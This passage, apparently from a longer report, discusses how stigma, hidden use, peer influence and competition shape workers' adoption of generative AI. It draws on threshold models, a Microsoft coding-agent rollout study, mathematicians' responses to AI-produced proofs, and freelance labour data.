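### When the penalty weakens or reverses

People who use AI may still penalise others for using it. Schilke, in *I Use AI at Work*, describes people who criticise others for using AI while using it themselves, and Almog's evaluators had all just worked with the AI whose use they marked down. This is evidence against a simple rule that frequent users do not penalise others. If that rule held, the penalty should shrink as use spreads, and workers should have less to fear from their bosses than from their peers, because leaders in organisations that provide AI are more often frequent users.

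Distinguishing use from dependence may reconcile these findings. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to check her drafts every day may not mind a colleague doing the same, but still think less of one who pastes in whatever it produces. The clinicians' ratings fit this distinction, since the doctor who used AI to verify a decision lost less than half as much in rated clinical skill as the doctor who relied on it to decide. If this is right, wider use will make ordinary help from AI respectable before it makes heavy reliance respectable.

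People also risk less when AI clearly helps with the task, as it does in coding and some writing, according to the Fuqua School of Business. This would make sense if observers partly consider why someone used the tool. A programmer who uses an agent to convert 300 files to a new format has an obvious reason other than laziness. A manager who uses a chatbot to congratulate her team has fewer excuses, because making the effort to write the message herself was part of its purpose.

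Reports differ on whether an employer's policy can remove the penalty. Blizovsky writes that the loss of trust in the Meyers experiments persisted where employers merely permitted AI, but was no longer statistically significant where they explicitly encouraged it. Tangermann writes that trust fell even in workplaces that encouraged AI. Blizovsky's account is probably the better guide because it is more specific and includes a chart from Bigman that compares policies. Both accounts could also describe the same result, since trust may have fallen by too little for the study to detect reliably. Either way, permission alone does not seem to protect workers, because it leaves open how using AI reflects on a person.

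In some workplaces, not using AI now looks worse than using it. Gaskell, in *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, summarises research on this, and the researchers called for clear rules on when staff may override an algorithm's advice. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees feel they must show that they use AI even when it slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped.

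Almog's rule also applies when an evaluator rewards reliance on AI. *λ* is then negative, and the threshold rises above the AI's accuracy. If the reward is worth a tenth as much as a correct answer, a worker should accept the AI's label even when she is 90% sure that her own is right. A manager who replaces a stigma against AI with one against independent judgment therefore still loses accuracy, because workers again give up correct answers to make a good impression.

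The same employer can also reward AI use and punish the signs of it. Tangermann describes the head of a technology recruiting company who banned AI-written messages from internal communication because her staff sent her so many. An employee of such a company might exaggerate her AI use in a performance review but hide it in an email.

### Hidden use

Some of Almog's freelancers wanted to conceal their AI use. When he asked those who expected feedback on their AI use whether they wanted this information included, about 30% asked him to remove it, even though the job required them to look at the AI's recommendations.

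People in many lines of work are trusted less when they disclose that they used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on such disclosures by people including professors, analysts, supervisors and creative workers. According to University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, more than 5,000 people took part, and trust in the person who disclosed fell significantly in every experiment. Describing AI as just a tool did not prevent the loss.

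However, the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that people lose even more trust if someone else exposes them. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by ten points and exposure lowers it by 25. Hiding then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 40%. That chance is close to zero for a programmer who used a chatbot to understand an error message, but much higher for a manager who sends her team long AI-written messages, since the Florida researchers found that employees can often recognise them. The people whose AI use stays hidden are therefore likely to be those who use it for private steps such as research, planning and checking.

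Clients' reactions give professionals another reason not to disclose that they use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 American adults rated doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic, even if they used it only for administration. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points to 3.32 for administrative use and 3.15 for help with treatment. The drops are small, but doctors gain nothing with such patients by telling them that they use AI to write letters.

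Research by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers, described in USC Marshall School of Business' *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?*, also links reluctance to disclose AI use with mistrust of an employer. A translator who finishes in half the time might reasonably suspect that her employer would double her workload if it knew. Some employees also have reason to hide their AI use because it breaks a rule. The American Management Association's *Your Biggest AI Innovators Might Be Breaking the Rules* (2026), based on a survey of 1,365 professionals, reports rapid growth in the use of AI tools that employers have not approved. The same survey found that trust in managers' handling of AI was rising, so mistrust cannot be the only cause of unapproved use. Such use is not always secret either, since a team leader may know about it and ignore it.

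People also conceal their use from researchers. Ling and colleagues (2025), whose work Almog cites, found that people under-report their use of AI even in a low-stakes university survey, because they want to make a good impression. Surveys may therefore underestimate use, particularly in occupations where AI is unpopular. They could overestimate it in companies that reward use, if staff exaggerate to researchers as they do to their managers. This makes it risky to compare adoption between artists and programmers, since artists have more reason to deny use and programmers have more reason to claim it.

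In fiction, private use of AI coexists with public opposition. Some of the British novelists in the University of Cambridge's survey used AI while intending to keep their own books out of AI training. That would be awkward to explain to readers, especially for a novelist who had signed an open letter. The figures do not show how many of the novelists kept their use quiet. Illustrators can also lose income by using AI openly. The comics artist whose clients came partly because of a refusal to use AI would risk losing them.

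### Why colleagues seem to abstain more than they do

Workers usually judge what is normal in their profession from what they see and hear, so hidden use makes AI use seem less common than it is. If 60 people in a department of 100 use AI and half of them hide it, a colleague who relies on appearances will count 30 users and conclude that 70 people abstain, when only 40 do. If a share *u* of the staff use AI and a share *h* of the users hide it, the apparent rate of abstention is 1 − *u*(1 − *h*), while the true rate is 1 − *u*.

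Hidden use can also conceal growth. Suppose that a year earlier 40 people used AI and a quarter of them hid it. There were 30 visible users then and there are 30 now, so nobody sees any change, although use has risen by half.

Voss (2026), a commentator on technology, applies the term "pluralistic ignorance" to this situation, in which each person uses AI, believes that the others do not, and keeps quiet. Users who think they are a small minority have more reason to hide, and each one who hides makes the minority look smaller to the rest. People who abstain wrongly believe that most of the profession agrees with them, and a professional body that consults its members in an open meeting may get the same impression.

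The face-value assumption is strong. Someone who hides her own use may well guess that others do too, and AI-written text is sometimes easy to recognise. The error is probably largest among people who do not use AI, because they have no hidden use of their own to generalise from and users may be least likely to confide in them. The experiments on ratings did not measure workers' estimates of how many of their colleagues use AI, so this part of the argument rests more on reasoning than on data.

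An anonymous survey within the department would correct a mistaken belief about how many people use AI. It would do less about the fear of disapproval, because that fear is often justified. Reif and colleagues' participants expected worse ratings for using AI, and observers did rate AI users worse. Almog found that workers themselves marked down other people for relying on AI, so they were not simply misjudging what evaluators wanted, a mistake that correct information might have fixed. If the head of the department announces that 60 of the 100 staff use AI, the 30 who hide it learn that others use it too, but not which colleagues would think less of them for it.

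## How use spreads between colleagues

A colleague who uses AI can do more for a hesitant worker than an announcement about how many people use it. If the worker watches her colleague use a coding agent, she sees what it can do with tasks like hers, and she has someone to ask when it goes wrong. If people she respects use it openly, she has less reason to fear that using it will count against her.

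Programmers learned about tools from each other long before generative AI. *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI* (Henley, 2026) cites a 2011 study in which developers rated watching their peers as one of the best ways to discover new tools. There are too many tools for anyone to try them all.

Help from colleagues may also matter more than courses. *Beyond Training* (2025) reports interviews with ten people who used Microsoft's Copilot at work. Six had learned mainly from colleagues and three mainly by trial and error, and none preferred formal training. One picked up a useful prompt by noticing a colleague's mistake in a group chat. Another had nobody to learn a related product with and found it isolating.

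In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, a study of a tool that sorts X-rays and does not generate text, doctors described how colleagues' use affects a tool's respectability. One doctor wanted to use it more if the rest of the team found it useful. Another said she might be put off if many people were not using it, so colleagues can also slow a tool's spread. A third thought that a recognised and widely used tool would be easier to defend if something went wrong.

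AI could weaken some of these contacts as it spreads. Chow and Deng (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, asked 248 knowledge workers to respond to imagined situations at work. They were less inclined to ask colleagues for help when the work involved AI, especially with brainstorming, although they were more willing to ask when AI use was visible. Responses to imagined situations are weak evidence of what people do, but a programmer who asks a chatbot instead of a colleague does miss a chance to see how that colleague works.

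### Granovetter's threshold model

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter analyzed what happens when each person's decision depends on how many others have already made it. He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before she does, the point at which the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the model to strikes and the spread of innovations.

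In a hypothetical office of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must use AI before that person will. One person has a threshold of 0 and will use AI even if nobody else does, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. When the person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows. The person with threshold 2 then joins them, and this continues until all 100 use AI.

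If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still starts, but nobody else is willing to act after seeing only one user. The process stops with one user and 99 abstainers.

The average threshold is 49.50 in the first office and 49.51 in the second, so a survey of attitudes would find no difference between them. Yet a visitor would take the first for an office of enthusiasts and the second for an office of opponents. Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". In the first office, for example, the person with threshold 99 may dislike AI as much as ever and use it only because all her colleagues do.

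In general, let *r*(*t*) be the share of people who have started by time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

A worker's threshold is the share of colleagues who must be using generative AI before that worker starts. If 60% have started by now, the share who will have started at the next step is the share with thresholds of 60% or less. If *r* is the share who have started and *F*(*r*) is the share with thresholds of *r* or less, the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone whose threshold has been reached is already a user.

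An office with a more natural distribution of thresholds can be just as unstable as one with exactly one person at each threshold. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, where the outcome depends on how widely the thresholds vary. If the standard deviation is 12, the process stops at about four users, but if it is 13, practically everyone joins. Granovetter put the critical value at about 12.2 and saw no obvious sociological reason for such a jump.

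Chance also affects how far use spreads. Suppose a large company has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0% to 99%, and forms departments of 100 at random. By Granovetter's calculation, 37% of the departments will have nobody willing to go first. Another 14% will have one such person but nobody willing to follow, so about half will end up with one user or none. A manager who compared departments might attribute the differences to leadership or training when they were due to chance.

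Friendships can also change the result. Granovetter imagined someone who joins once 50% of a crowd has acted. If 48 of 100 people have acted and she counts everyone equally, she holds back. But if she knows 20 of the 100, 15 of whom have acted, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers, her weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so she joins.

The simple model assumes that people can see what everyone else does and that nobody who starts stops. Hidden use breaks the first assumption, since use that colleagues can't see doesn't bring them closer to their own thresholds. The second assumption did not hold in a large trial of Microsoft's Copilot in office software. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tracked 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, a random half of whom received access. Over 90% of those with access used it at least once, but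 the share using it in a given week fell from a peak of 55% to around 37%. When people stop, the number of users can fall back below some colleagues' thresholds.

In the trial, workers with access used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm explained 25.6% of the variation in use, more than twice as much as the worker's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents. The threshold model predicts such differences between firms, but differences in training or management, which Dillon and colleagues could not observe, could also produce them.

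One study found little sign that nearby colleagues mattered. A worker's predicted use rose by at most 0.65 percentage points when the share of coworkers with a licence went from zero to the median of 11.9%. However, the typical worker had only one close colleague with access, who may not have used it much, so the study was a weak test of what happens when a quarter of a department takes up a tool.

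### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

In early 2026 Microsoft gave its engineers two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Both run from the command line, the text window where programmers type instructions to the computer. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) uses the company's logs and personnel records to study tens of thousands of these engineers. Its analysis of who started using the agents covers only Copilot CLI, because access to Claude Code was restricted.

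The researchers began with every employee with a software engineer's job title. They removed two large divisions with broad access to Claude Code, anyone else who had ever held a licence for it, and anyone who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January. The remaining engineers had not yet used Copilot CLI but could start on any day. The study followed them until 29 April.

A full list of eligible people lets researchers identify those who never used a tool. They cannot do this by looking for traces of AI in public code, because some people use AI without leaving any. But engineers at Microsoft had been able to use GitHub Copilot in their code editors for years, so those who never opened the new tool were not necessarily refusing generative AI.

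In the data, each engineer has one entry per week until the week she first uses the tool, and none after that. The model therefore estimates the chance that someone who has not started will start this week. If *p* is that chance, the model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *γ* + *βX* + *δS*.

The term *α* stands for the calendar week and *γ* for the engineer's division. *X* contains data on her from before the rollout: career stage, years at Microsoft, how many code changes she submitted and how often she used Copilot in her editor. *S* is her colleagues' use of Copilot CLI over the previous 14 days. The weights *β* and *δ* measure how strongly *X* and *S* are associated with her starting to use the tool.

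Murphy-Hill and colleagues looked at three kinds of colleague an engineer has. The first is her reviewers, the engineers with whom she had exchanged at least three code reviews in the 13 weeks before the rollout. The second is everyone under the same senior manager (her manager's manager), and the third is her direct manager.

The results are changes in odds, which are easy to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If an engineer with no colleagues on the tool has a 2% chance of starting in any week, her odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.020. Odds that are 216% higher are 3.16 times as high, or about 0.064, which is a chance of about 6%. Over 16 weeks, her chance of starting would be 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 28%, at 2% a week and 63% at 6% a week.

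| Who already used Copilot CLI | Odds of first use | Weekly chance, if 2% without them | Chance over 16 weeks | Odds of retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No such colleagues | – | 2.0% | 28% | – |
| A quarter or more of her reviewers | 54% higher | 3.0% | 39% | rose similarly |
| Her direct manager | 82% higher | 3.6% | 44% | 22% higher |
| More than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager | 216% higher | 6.1% | 63% | 66% higher |

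The 2% is an assumption. The 16-week figures are also based on the assumption that her colleagues used the tool from the first week. Few of them can have started that early, so the true gaps over the whole period were presumably smaller.

An engineer counted as retained if she used the tool on at least five of the 14 days from her first use. This separates engineers who tried it once from those who kept using it, but two weeks is a short time in which to judge a habit. Engineers who had used Copilot heavily in their editors had 83% higher odds of trying the new tool, but all groups of earlier Copilot users had 12% to 15% lower odds of staying with it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest this is because they had a familiar alternative to go back to. Career stage and years at the company made little difference to whether engineers tried the tool or stayed with it.

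In the study, colleagues' use was associated with continued use as well as first use, though the link to continued use was weaker. Engineers with many users under their senior manager had 66% higher odds of retention than those with none, and the busiest coders had 31% higher odds than engineers who had submitted no code changes. The trade publication LeadDev summed up the study by saying that first use is social and sustained use depends on how well the tool fits the work, which is a sharper division than these figures support.

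Those who started also had more finished work to show each other. The researchers counted the merged pull requests, or code changes accepted into a project, of engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January. They forecast how many these engineers would have merged without the agents, using 461 earlier days of data and the output of engineers who never used either one. The early adopters merged 24% more than the forecast, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain showed no clear sign of fading by the end of April. The researchers also ran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect, which makes it less likely that the method itself produced the gain.

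However, engineers chose whether to start, and some may have started because a busy project was beginning. The same engineers merged about 50% more changes in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they did not use one, but their tasks may have been easier in the weeks of heavy use. Counting merged changes also overstates the output of people who split their work into small pieces. The researchers acknowledge these problems and that they work for a company that sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

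### Influence or similarity

Engineers at Microsoft were more likely to start using generative AI if their colleagues had, but that does not prove that the colleagues influenced them. Similar people tend to work on the same teams, a pattern sociologists call homophily, and they may take up the same tool for their own reasons.

Suppose one team of 50 works mostly on the command line, and each member has a 6% chance of trying the agent in any week. Another team of 50 designs screens and menus, and each member has a 1% chance. Colleagues have no influence on each other. After eight weeks, about 39% of the first team use the agent, against 8% of the second. A researcher who studies those who have not started would find that people with more users around them are six times as likely to start in the following week, even though the difference comes entirely from the kind of work they do.

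A manager's push can also be mistaken for influence between colleagues. If a senior manager praises the agent at a meeting, all her staff hear it at once, but some try it that week and others a month later. In the data, the early users appear to have persuaded the later ones.

The model's weekly terms remove the effects of anything that reached the whole company at the same time, such as the general release of Copilot CLI in February. Its division terms remove lasting differences between divisions, and the researchers also adjust for each engineer's earlier coding and use of Copilot. These adjustments cannot remove differences between teams within a division, or the effect of a push by one senior manager in a particular month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues say that they cannot separate influence from homophily, and that a manager's use may coincide with open or implied instructions.

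This objection applies most to the largest association in the study, since engineers under the same senior manager share that manager's messages, budget and priorities. If people mainly started because they had watched a colleague work, we would expect reviewers to have the strongest association with first use, because they see each other's code, but they had the weakest. This suggests that shared circumstances account for a good part of the 216%. The evidence isn't conclusive, because many reviewers work under the same senior manager, which makes the associations hard to separate, and a quarter of someone's reviewers may be a single person.

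LeadDev's claim that adoption "spreads through peers, not mandates" goes beyond the evidence, because the study did not measure mandates and so could not compare them with peer influence. Earlier surveys don't settle the question either. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025), a study of what drives developers' use of generative AI, describes the findings on team and company influence as mixed.

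In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), 474 students at a liberal arts college estimated on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, while 62.0% reported using it at least occasionally during the semester. Groups that used it more also gave higher estimates. They may have started because they thought everyone else had, or they may have judged everyone else by themselves and their friends. If hidden use misleads people, these students should have underestimated how many of their peers used AI, but the two figures give no sign that they did. However, the two questions asked about different levels of use, individual guesses varied widely, and students may hide their use from teachers more than from each other.

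### Experiments on peer influence

To separate influence from similarity, a researcher has to decide who sees whom. Balmori, Cristia and Talamas Marcos (2026) registered such an experiment, *AI Adoption Spillovers*, in June. It seats students at random and records every screen, so the researchers know who used AI and whose screens each student could see. They plan to test whether having more students in front makes someone more likely to use AI, and then to estimate the effect of seeing those students use it. Random seating removes homophily because friends cannot choose to sit together. But a student with many others in front of her is probably near the back of the room, where she may also feel less watched and so freer to use AI.

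An experiment with parents of teenagers offers some evidence that other people's use of AI raises demand for it. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. Each parent named a price for four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers then took the price each parent had given for the situation closest to the actual share and compared it with a randomly drawn sum of money. Parents whose price was higher than the sum got the subscription, and the others got the money, which gave parents a financial reason to answer honestly.

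The average price rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers, and was more than 60% higher at 80% use than at 20%. Homophily cannot explain the increase, because the same parents answered for all four situations. They might have guessed what the researchers were looking for, but real money gave them a reason not to adjust their answers to match.

The researchers also told a random half of the parents about a field experiment in which students who had used AI without restrictions later did nearly 20% worse in quantitative reasoning. These parents came to believe that such use harms skills, and 57% of them said they would prefer a world in which no students used AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. Yet they were still willing to pay about as much as the others, and the amount rose just as steeply with other teenagers' use. In follow-up experiments,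 learning that more teenagers used AI did not improve parents' opinion of it or weaken their support for a ban. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that parents were responding to social pressure and had not learned from others that the product was good.

The experiment shows that other people's use can increase demand without increasing approval. But parents choosing for their children are in a very different position from engineers choosing a coding tool, and a colleague who shares her prompts provides help as well as pressure. Murphy-Hill and colleagues recorded whether engineers opened Copilot CLI and how often they came back, but not whether they approved of it.

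## Competition with rivals who use AI: mathematicians and freelancers

Like the parents in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment, skilled workers who compete for jobs, commissions or credit can feel pressure to use a tool they would rather nobody used. Once some of them use AI to produce more, charge less or deliver sooner, employers and clients begin to expect the same from everyone. Even workers who still think their field would be better off without AI are then at a disadvantage if they don't use it.

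### A payoff table for two workers

Suppose two young mathematicians, Ana and Ben, are competing for one permanent job worth 10 points to each of them. If both use AI, or neither does, each has a 50% chance of getting it. If only one uses AI, that person publishes more and has a 90% chance. Both dislike working with AI, and each loses 2 points in enjoyment and learning by using it. The table gives the points each can expect.

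| | Ben abstains | Ben uses AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana abstains | Ana 5, Ben 5 | Ana 1, Ben 7 |
| Ana uses AI | Ana 7, Ben 1 | Ana 3, Ben 3 |

If Ben doesn't use AI, Ana gets 7 points by using it and 5 by abstaining. If Ben uses it, she gets 3 by using it and 1 by abstaining. She should therefore use AI whatever Ben does, and the same is true of him. They end up with 3 points each, although both would have had 5 if neither had used it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

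More generally, let *V* be the value of the job, *q* the chance that a lone user gets it, and *c* the personal cost of using AI. Using AI is the better choice, whatever the rival does, when

*c* < (*q* − ½)*V*.

In the example the right-hand side is 4, and *c* is only 2. With a weaker tool that gave a lone user a 60% chance, the right-hand side would be 1, and both would abstain. A better tool can turn two abstainers into users without weakening their objections. But the right-hand side can never exceed 5, so someone whose *c* is 6 would still refuse to use AI, even if refusing made her certain to lose the job.

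The table assumes that the prize is fixed. If AI made the job worth 16 points when both rivals used it, each would get 6 points and both would prefer the world with AI. Academic mathematics is closer to the fixed case, at least in the short run, since universities do not create more permanent posts just because mathematicians prove more theorems.

### What AI proved, and how quickly

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), some mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone then began to try them. Ernest Ryu of UCLA, who was sceptical but optimistic, chose a 1983 problem about a method for finding the minimum of a function. ChatGPT kept giving him incorrect proofs, but he saved the correct steps and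 fed them back to it. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. He has since taken a job at OpenAI.

In February 2026, AI models solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof. Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, still considered the subject "quite safe" that month. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that he had seen no plausible example of a model producing a genuinely new idea. In April, none of the mathematicians Quanta Magazine interviewed feared that their subject would become obsolete.

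The results then became much harder to dismiss. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) lists the disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and ten more advances in August. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, which is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a million-dollar award. On 6 October it released more than 700 further manuscripts. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. He published a computer-checkable proof of 17 million lines the same day, according to Pagel (2026) in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

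Mathematicians' mood changed with the results. In early August, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk at OpenAI's offices called "The End of Mathematics". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he thought the loss of all human expertise was unlikely but possible, and wanted mathematicians to adapt urgently. After the September announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. Two days later, Ken Ono told about 150 people at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that would not exist. The angry audience kept interrupting him, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). They may have found the warning harder to take from Ono, a former AI doubter who now works for the start-up Axiom Math. Physics Today's *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it* (2026)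 describes his move.

### What the Fields medallists object to

On 11 September, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that he had signed with 24 other Fields medallists, including Hairer. They object to AI companies using famous problems to test how capable their models are. A famous problem is useful to mathematicians largely because people who try to solve it develop new methods, which others then discuss, simplify and teach. Until recently, a solution was good evidence that somebody had gained this kind of understanding, but a company that wants only the solution can now get it without the understanding. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground" for new ideas. They also complain that companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work.

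A mathematician can agree with the declaration and still use AI every day. It accepts that AI could enhance and accelerate mathematical study, and Tao is one of the best-known advocates of AI in mathematics. Signing the declaration therefore doesn't mean refusing to use AI. It had over 7,000 signatures within a week, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts, a website of essays by mathematicians.

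In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, and his decision not to sign did not mean he approved of the companies. But he thinks the letter treats understanding as the right priority for everyone, whereas many mathematicians, including him, care about solving problems for its own sake. If he is right, AI threatens the problem-solvers more directly, because it does the part of the work they enjoy.

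Gowers has also lost to a rival method. His group in Cambridge tries to make computers prove theorems by working out how people do it. Language models can now prove interesting theorems without such insights, which removes one of the main motives for the group's work. He still thinks the work is worth doing.

### How mathematicians' practice changed

Abrishami found for the research group Epoch AI that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). About 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* that about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions by November.

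Disclosure can rise faster than use if authors who already used AI start to admit it. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) shows how large the gap between disclosed and actual use could be. De Bie checked all 152 new papers in two fields over five days in mid-September. In 53 of them (35%), the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself. In eight they reported only other uses, such as language editing, and in six they stated that they had used none. The other 85 had no statement. Of the 67 papers with a statement, 79% reported mathematical use. Authors who used AI had more reason to write a statement, so the true share was probably between 35% and 79%. De Bie then emailed the authors to ask for statements, and several promised to add one, which would raise the disclosure rate without any change in use.

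In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes asking models to find references, write code, look for counterexamples and attempt proofs. When an argument looks promising, he gives it to two or three other models to criticise, then reads it critically himself. He sees no good reason to let a machine prove a minor lemma but not the main theorem. He uses these tools despite being "extremely concerned" about AI's environmental, economic and political consequences.

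Baker (2026) writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that he has used AI to prove new theorems, prepare teaching notes and proofread exams. He thinks arguing about whether AI is good or bad misses the point, because it exists and mathematicians have to protect what matters to them. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London spent a day using GPT-5.5 Pro for routine work that would once have taken weeks. According to The Decoder, he wrote on X that he felt more like a conductor than a whole orchestra. He expects some academics to hold out against AI to the end, like John Henry, the folk hero who worked himself to death competing with a steam drill.

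Some mathematicians decline to use AI. Peter Scholze, who also signed the medallists' declaration, thinks about his mathematics without it and avoids reading AI-written text, according to *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, a news item from the IMA, a British mathematical society. De Bie used no AI for his survey of papers. He thought it would have been great at sending the emails, but he enjoyed the contact with people.

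Scholze directs a research institute, so he risks little by not using AI. Idrissi and Baker also hold established university posts but use AI heavily, so fear of losing a job to a rival doesn't explain their choice well. The payoff table should apply best to people who don't yet have a permanent post.

### The survey of graduate students and postdocs

Brandenberger and colleagues, three mathematicians at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release, which may have made some of them more pessimistic.

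The survey spread through departmental mailing lists and word of mouth, and Brandenberger and colleagues describe it as an informal temperature check. People who were anxious about AI may have been more willing to answer. The question was also about a change in probability, so a fall from 90% to 85% counts the same as a decision to leave. The figure suggests widespread worry, but it can't predict how many will leave.

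Most respondents used AI for something. When asked which tasks they used it for, 227 answered, and most of the others used it minimally. Respondents gave reasons in written comments, some of which closely match the payoff table. One "would strongly prefer to never use AI in math" but felt pressure to keep up with people who worked faster with it. This person would strictly follow a field-wide agreement on AI, perhaps using even less than it allowed. Another saw no moral problem with trained mathematicians using AI but would shut the tools down outside mathematics "in a heartbeat" if there were a switch.

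One doctoral student does not use AI because this is a critical time to learn to solve problems, but is competing with many students who do. Those students have more publications, which may make them more attractive to employers. The student also doubts that people are honest about how much they use it.

Rivals' use changes what people work on as well as how they work:

- One respondent had dropped at least two projects, because AI might solve a well-known conjecture after she had spent two months on it.
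- Another thought it no longer possible to publish partial results, since somebody else might quickly publish a full solution.
- A third had spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI immediately found a much shorter one. This person now leaves such proofs to AI and concentrates on concepts.
- Several had become reluctant to share unfinished work.

Keeping up also costs money. Of the 181 people who answered a question about paying for subscriptions, 62% paid at least partly out of their own pocket. One respondent feared a job market divided between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't. If all candidates buy the same subscription, they all spend money and none gains an advantage.

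These comments are a random selection of about half of those that Brandenberger and colleagues received, so they show which experiences exist and roughly what people wrote about, but not how common each experience is. Some respondents had found AI useful or were excited by it. One mostly wanted to know the answers and did not mind how they were found. For that person, the cost *c* in the formula is close to zero, and there is no dilemma.

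### Why agreements to abstain are hard to keep

Ana and Ben could agree not to use AI, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, and it would work only if everyone else who wants the job joined too. One survey respondent belonged to a research group that had committed to working on a problem with little AI involvement. A visiting graduate student who had made no such commitment heard the group present its unfinished work and later sent its leader an AI-generated proof.

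Mathematicians have had more success in changing what people compete for. In August, a group of Caltech undergraduates announced a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems. Anthropic had agreed to provide $1 million in computing credits, and OpenAI pledged the same. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about 2,000 mathematicians signed an open letter against the event, and about 2,000 people applied to take part or judge. Tao and Sergei Gukov, a Caltech professor, got the two sides talking. By late September, the two sides had agreed that teams would look for new proofs of old results, including some that are long and hard to understand, and that some teams would get two months with mentors to write up their work. Both AI companies had withdrawn by then, OpenAI on its own initiative and Anthropic by mutual agreement.

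Under the new format, a team with AI still has an advantage in finding proofs, but a proof that nobody can explain is worth less. Journals and conferences can change the incentives in a similar way through rules on disclosure and authorship.

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. He admits that he fears for his own job. His argument points to the public, which is missing from the payoff table and may gain from a proof even if Ana and Ben both lose. An agreement between two workers not to use AI can benefit them while harming the people who pay for their work.

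### Freelancers: when the client has the tool

Freelance translators and illustrators compete with other freelancers who use AI and with clients who use it themselves. This makes their situation worse than Ana's, because she can restore her even chance of getting the job by using AI. An illustrator can't win back a commission by working faster if the client has already made the picture with AI.

Demand for some freelance work fell soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted job advertisements on a large freelancing platform into 116 groups of skills. Demand for skills that AI could replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50% compared with the expected trend. The fall was steepest for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled, which helps programmers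 who can move into such work but does little for literary translators.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative AI on Employment*, found that Upwork freelancers in writing-related occupations got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less after ChatGPT's release. A good reputation did not seem to help much. The study covers only the first months after the release, when the tools were far weaker than they are now.

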